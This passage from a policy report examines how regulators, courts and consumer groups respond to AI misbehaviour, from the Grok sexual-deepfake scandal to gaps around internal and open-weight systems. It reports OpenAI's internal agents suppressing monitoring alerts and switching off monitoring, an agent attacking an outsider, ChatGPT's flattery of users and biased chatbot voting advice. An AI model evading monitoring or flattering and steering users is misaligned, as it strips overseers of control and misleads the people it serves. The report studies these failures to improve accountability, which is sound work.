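| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | | Limit Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
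| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Announce limits on undressing real people |
| 15–16 January | A woman shown in such images sues xAI; California sends a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| February | British and Irish data protection authorities open investigations; Ofcom starts its own tests | |
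| By 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation | Tighten X's age checks |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | |

### Which step came before each change?

X first responded by warning users and left Grok unchanged. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI later took the same approach when it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly producing child sexual abuse material with Grok, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI itself (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Suing users may deter some of them, but it doesn't make the model less likely to produce such images when asked.

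The first real change, the paywall, came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the day after the Commission's order to keep documents. Rankin describes it as a response to bans as well as investigations, but Indonesia's block came a day after the paywall. Public anger was also growing that week and could have prompted the change on its own. The paywall greatly reduced the number of people who could make the images on X, but paying users could continue, and Virginia argued in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

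By the time of the second change, on 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and California had just announced its own investigation. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. People were angry in many other places too, so legal risk probably influenced at least the choice of where to apply the change.

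The link between enforcement and correction is clearest for the age checks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proof of age. It told the company, which fixed the problem immediately. But Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It then dropped the child-safety parts of its case without deciding whether X had broken the law.

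Neither the paywall nor the age checks required any change to the model. The limits of 14 January may have been a filter, new instructions or a deeper change, and outsiders cannot tell whether xAI also retrained Grok.

### How well the repair held

On 15 January Ofcom (2026) called the new limits "a welcome development", but they had large gaps. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia alleges that users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website, and that they openly traded prompts to get around the limits. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still online. Those images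 should have been removed, but old images don't prove that Grok was still making new ones.

Ofcom could investigate Grok on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone app. In its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with each other on the service. For pornographic images made in the app, the Act requires only age checks.

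Ofcom checked some of X's work itself. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on X, in which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices. This is much better than relying on the company's description. But Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for X's reply to its questions, citing an absolute exemption, so the public cannot compare what X told Ofcom with what Grok did afterwards.

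The national blocks were faster and more complete. Malaysia's took effect within about three weeks of the tool's launch, and both Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within a few weeks, after receiving promises of better safeguards. Ofcom cannot block a service itself. It must ask a court, and can do so only while the service is still breaking the law. A quick partial fix can therefore make this sanction, Ofcom's strongest, harder to get. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, suggests a new power to require companies to take interim action in urgent cases. That power would have been useful in January 2026, but a regulator that can order immediate changes to what people may publish needs firm limits.

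### Where the cases stand

Eleven months after the scandal, the slower proceedings have produced very little. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October and planned another update before the end of the year. No decision by the British or Irish data protection authority has become public, and California's letter has not led to any known ruling.

The European Commission's case against X was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. It concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These are strong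 points for the Commission because anyone can check them against X's own documents.

The procedure is still slow. The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and consider the reply before it can impose a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2026, it sent Meta preliminary findings on scam advertisements in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, it would issue preliminary findings on Grok in the second half of 2028.

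Vergnolle also doubts that the EU's new ban on AI systems that undress people will help much if the Commission fails to enforce the rules it already had. Her doubt is reasonable, but the ban does close a gap, because it applies to AI systems themselves, including standalone apps, while the DSA case is about X as a platform.

The US states of Virginia and Oregon are suing X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), under state consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the images and an order against further violations. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, and Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that abusers had turned one girl's school photos into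 illegal images. Compensation is the remedy that matters for the teenagers, because a better filter can't undo the harm already done to them.

### A withdrawal that no enforcer ordered

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users without any request from a regulator or court. By its own account, it finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI later said that the new training had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to hold back models that failed.

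The withdrawal was technically easy because the older version was still available. X could also have switched off Grok's image editing within hours, so the companies' differing interests probably explain why X took so much longer to act. Many ChatGPT users publicly called the flattery ridiculous, and OpenAI risked losing their trust. Grok's image editing was attracting people to X, and Musk praised the platform's growth while the images were spreading, according to Dupré. When misbehaviour brings in customers, a company has much less reason to stop it before an enforcer steps in.

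User pressure is also limited to behaviour that users can see and dislike. After users complained about a flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Adam Raine's parents blame GPT-4o for their son's death, but he died two weeks before that update came out. His conversations with ChatGPT were private, so other users could not compare them with their own.

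## Which kinds of misbehaviour does no enforcer reach?

Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI over his death because they had his chat history, a serious loss and a defendant based in California. Many people whom an AI system treats badly lack at least one of these. Some have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and others cannot find a company to sue.

### What reaches the American federal courts

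For *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) searched the US government's archive of federal court opinions for texts that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. After removing those in which AI was incidental, they had 559 opinions from 2006 to April 2026. They developed their categories by hand on small samples and used the language model GPT-5 to sort the rest.

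In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool in the proceedings, mostly because a party had submitted documents that a chatbot wrote. The other 342 concern disputes about AI itself:

| Subject | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination | 22 | 6% |
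| Competition | 18 | 5% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because their totals include the courtroom-tool cases. The percentages in the text are out of 559 cases and those in the main table are out of 469, so harmful conduct makes up 6.8% in the text and 8.1% in the table. The table seems to count 127 courtroom-tool cases instead of 217, possibly because somebody swapped two digits. Intellectual property is the most common subject of the disputes about AI whichever total is used.

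Individuals were the plaintiffs in 44% of the 342 opinions, companies in 40%, investors in 7% and government bodies in 6%. Even the small category of harmful conduct contains little about what AI systems say to people. It includes a suit against a railway that allegedly relied on AI to monitor its tracks instead of fencing them, and a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying.

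Yu and colleagues then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2026. Safety failures made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination accounted for about 15% of incidents and 5% of opinions. Intellectual property made up a larger share of the opinions than of the incidents, where the closest category had only two entries.

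Safety failures have no counterpart among the court cases partly because the database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort cases by legal claim. A driverless car's crash could be a safety failure in the database and negligence in court. The gap for discrimination is more informative because both use roughly the same category, although only one person matched the two sets of labels.

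The study also leaves out state courts and cases that settled without a written opinion. Of the 13 complaints against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix list from two days in October 2026, 12 went to state courts. Federal opinions are therefore a poor guide to how often people sue over a chatbot's behaviour, but they show what stops such suits.

### Why suits fail before anyone examines the AI

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury to that plaintiff. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), this requirement has made many American privacy laws hard to enforce, whereas the GDPR gives people a right to go to court and lets non-profits bring complaints on their behalf. Plaintiffs with standing may still have agreed to arbitration when they accepted the terms of service. A private arbitrator then decides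 the dispute, usually for one customer at a time and without a published ruling.

Online platforms can also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court applied it to an algorithm that allegedly recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, so the court never examined whether the algorithm caused harm. The defence should be weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the text.

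People who sue over discrimination under the US Constitution must prove that somebody intended it, which is very hard if the discrimination comes from a model's training. Employment law is less strict than Yu and colleagues suggest, because it also allows some claims based on unequal effects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants over 40 are making such a claim about AI screening software. But a rejected applicant still needs figures on how the software treated thousands of other people.

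Such evidence is also hard to get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which claimants must show why they need access to a system but often cannot do so without that access. Defendants in 24 criminal proceedings asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA traces, and courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of them.

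In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey court was persuaded partly by the history of a similar program. Experts who examined that program's code under an earlier court order had found an undocumented design choice that could make suspects look guiltier. American civil courts generally allow wider access to evidence than criminal courts do, so a customer suing over a chatbot may have a better chance of getting it. Still, the first person to challenge a system has the hardest task, because they have no earlier examination to cite.

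### Small harms and quiet influence

Suppose an airline's chatbot overstates a baggage fee by €4 to 500,000 customers. Together they lose €2 million, but nobody will sue over €4. A consumer association that notices the error could stop it, though few customers would register to get their money back. American class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people, exist for such cases. They account for 37 of the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs. They work less well for discrimination, because rejected applicants have different qualifications and a court may decide that their claims shouldn't be heard together.

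Some small effects carry no penalty. If four million voters ask a chatbot for advice and it moves one in 200 of them towards a party, it has shifted 20,000 votes, yet no voter can prove that theirs was among them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) argues that biased answers don't seem to count as disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. The Dutch data protection authority found a strong bias in chatbots' voting advice in 2025 but only issued a warning. Restraint has merits, since a regulator with power over political bias would have to decide what counts as balanced.

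Flattery causes a similar problem for individuals. A chatbot may tell a user that a weak business plan is brilliant, and the user may then invest €40,000 in it and lose the money. "Brilliant" is an opinion, so no association can disprove it with a document. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) concludes that answers which mislead without being inaccurate will very probably escape the AI Act's ban on manipulation because the ban requires significant harm. The paper wrongly describes the ban as limited to intentional and subliminal techniques, but its point about harm is sound.

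American state attorneys general have a more promising theory. In a joint letter in December 2025, they called flattering and delusional answers "dark patterns", a term for designs that trick or pressure users, and warned that these could break existing state laws (Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025)). Eight states have since made flattery part of their suits against OpenAI. Many customers enjoy a friendly chatbot, and a judge will have to decide how much of the flattery is unlawful.

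### Near-misses and systems that stay inside a company

If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and the pharmacist notices, the patient is unharmed and has no claim for negligence, even though the same error could harm the next patient. Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, lost his case partly because the journalist who read the answer didn't believe it. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover near misses either, because it applies only to incidents that led to harm.

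Several enforcers can act without a victim. The association that sued the clinic in Hamm did not have to find a misled patient, and California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI is largely about the danger of another escape. But these enforcers can't act on a near-miss until they hear of it, and the pharmacist has no duty to tell them.

Companies also use AI systems that outsiders never see. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than public products. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A company could, for example, use an internal system to study users' emotional reactions and make its app harder to leave, which would affect users who never interact with that system.

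Kwon and Casper found gaps in all the laws they compared:

- Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a system into service for its own use is generally covered, but the scope of the exemption for research is in dispute.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use and require quarterly summaries. Neither defines when use is "extensive" enough to count, and neither provides for independent checks.
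- A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code and model weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company releases a system.

Internal systems also change continuously and have no release date at which a regulator could examine them. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone. The public knows this only because OpenAI disclosed it. California and Iowa are now challenging the company's testing in court, but they sued after its agents had attacked someone outside the company. There might have been no case if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems.

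### Open models and chains of agents

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run it. A court can order the developer to take the weights down, but this doesn't remove the copies on thousands of private computers. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, but it could not stop Italians from running the company's published models at home.

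A business that builds a downloaded model into its chatbot is still a deployer, so the clinic in Hamm would have been just as liable with an open model. The gap is in enforcement against anonymous operators and private users. Someone can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version under a pseudonym, which leaves no company to sue. People who use it for personal purposes aren't deployers under the AI Act. Criminal law applies to those who make illegal images, but the police have to find them one by one.

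AI agents create the opposite difficulty because too many companies are involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The newspaper knew whose model it was testing. But suppose a shop buys an agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model and connected it to a third company's payment service. If the agent charges customers twice, each company can blame the others, and the records needed to settle the matter are split among all four companies.

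The AI Act makes this harder. Providers must report a serious incident only once they can establish a causal link to their system, or at least a reasonable likelihood of one. Providers of high-risk systems must design ways for humans to oversee the agent, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no clear duty to implement them all. Who supervises the agent also depends on who made the underlying model.

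Holding the deployer liable, as the courts did with Air Canada and the clinic, solves much of the problem for customers who deal with a shop directly. It works less well when the customer also uses an agent. If a shop's chatbot gives false information to a customer's purchasing agent, no human reads it. The EU's law on misleading practices is based on what would mislead the average consumer, and it is unclear how a court would apply that test to the consumer's software.

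### Enforcers and gaps compared

The table rates each type of enforcer by what it has achieved so far. Pending cases count as "partly". Competitors have no column because no competitor is known to have stopped an AI system from misbehaving in any of these ways.

| Misbehaviour | European regulators | US attorneys general and the FTC | Consumer associations | Campaign groups and injured people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
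| False statements | Partly: DeepSeek's clearer warnings | Partly: Texas settlement with Pieces | Reached: clinic in Hamm | Reached: Munich publisher against Google |
| Small, widespread harms | Partly: Dutch warning about voting advice | Partly: eight states' suits, which include poor tax advice | Partly: ruling against Snap | Partly: 37 class-action opinions |
| Flattery and manipulation | Not: harm threshold, as *Beyond Accuracy* argues | Partly: eight states' suits | Not: Bamberg ruling on a countdown | Partly: Garcia's design claims |
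| Near-misses | Partly: DeepSeek case, which needed no victim | Partly: California's nuisance claim | Partly: clinic in Hamm | Not: Walters lost |
| Internal systems | Partly: AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly: California's suit | Not: no known case | Partly: LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack |
| Open-weight models | Partly: DeepSeek's service blocked, copies untouched | Not: no known case | Not: no known case | Not: no known case |
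| Agents across several firms | Not: obstacles that Gardhouse and colleagues describe | Partly: eight states' suits cite rogue agents | Not: no known case | Not: no known case |

Only false statements have a column entry that says "reached", and in both cases the claimant could name the company and show the sentence.

### A right to sue under the AI Act

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a proposal for AI governance that draws mainly on North Carolina, recommends turning official duties into rights where the harm warrants it. An affected person could then enforce a duty through a complaint or lawsuit. For the AI Act, the obvious candidate is the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, because breaches are easy to prove.

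The main objection is over-enforcement, and Germany's abusive warning letters show the danger is real. Legislators could reduce it by allowing injunctions but no fixed damages, so nobody earns money from a missing label. Conflicting rulings are harder to prevent. California's courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, but that proceeding doesn't bind the courts of nine states hearing similar claims. In the EU, national courts can ask the Court of Justice for a common answer, though the dispute between the two pharmacists took almost seven years.

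A right to sue also achieves little if people don't use it. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) finds India's consumer protection law broadly adequate for AI, yet reports no AI-related consumer cases in the courts. It suggests low awareness and a lack of technical capacity as possible reasons. By contrast, Indians often sue over the use of their name, face or voice, and such claims are especially valuable to celebrities, who can afford lawyers.

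In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to get evidence about AI systems and prove that they caused harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does explicitly cover software, and it applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It should help people with physical injuries or medically recognised psychological harm, but it won't help a traveller who loses €400 because of a wrong answer.

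### Access for testers and duties to report

Vetted testers with access to logs could find small, widespread harms that no single user notices. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets and private conversations, and that it would cost too much. Cen and colleagues' partial answer is that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to hand over its model could instead provide user logs, unlimited test questions and the computing power to run them. They propose that courts weigh relevance, proportionality and necessity, starting from what the claimant has to prove. A customer who was falsely promised a refund might need only one transcript, while a rejected job applicant might need the results for thousands of other applicants.

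The cost objection is strongest for small deployers. A clinic whose chatbot has 40 conversations a day can't reasonably maintain a secure system for outside researchers, so a general duty should probably be limited to large providers.

Wider reporting duties could bring near-misses and internal failures to light, but the company would still decide what to report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which disclosure rules fail: they require the wrong information, nobody verifies it, or disclosing it changes nothing. The paper is about training data, but the lack of verification is also a problem for incident reports. If a company reports no incidents, the authority can't tell whether the company is careful or isn't looking for them.

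Companies' honest reports can also be used against them. California's complaint does this with OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives other companies a reason to write less down. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA. Pilots who report promptly usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and caused no accident. A similar rule for AI near-misses seems worthwhile, as long as it doesn't protect companies once somebody has been hurt.

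### Money for associations

Consumer associations have the best record against false statements, and with more staff they could test far more chatbots. The EU's Representative Actions Directive requires member states to ensure that legal costs don't keep qualified entities from suing, and mentions public funding as one way to do this. The funding need not be large. One percent of the €37 million that Italy's data protection authority collected in 2025 would be €370,000, more than a quarter of what noyb spent that year.

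An association that depends on fines may choose cases for the money, and one that depends on a ministry may hesitate to criticise the government's own chatbots. Fixed multi-year grants would weaken both incentives. If the grants paid for testing and published results, regulators and injured people could also use the evidence without repeating the work.
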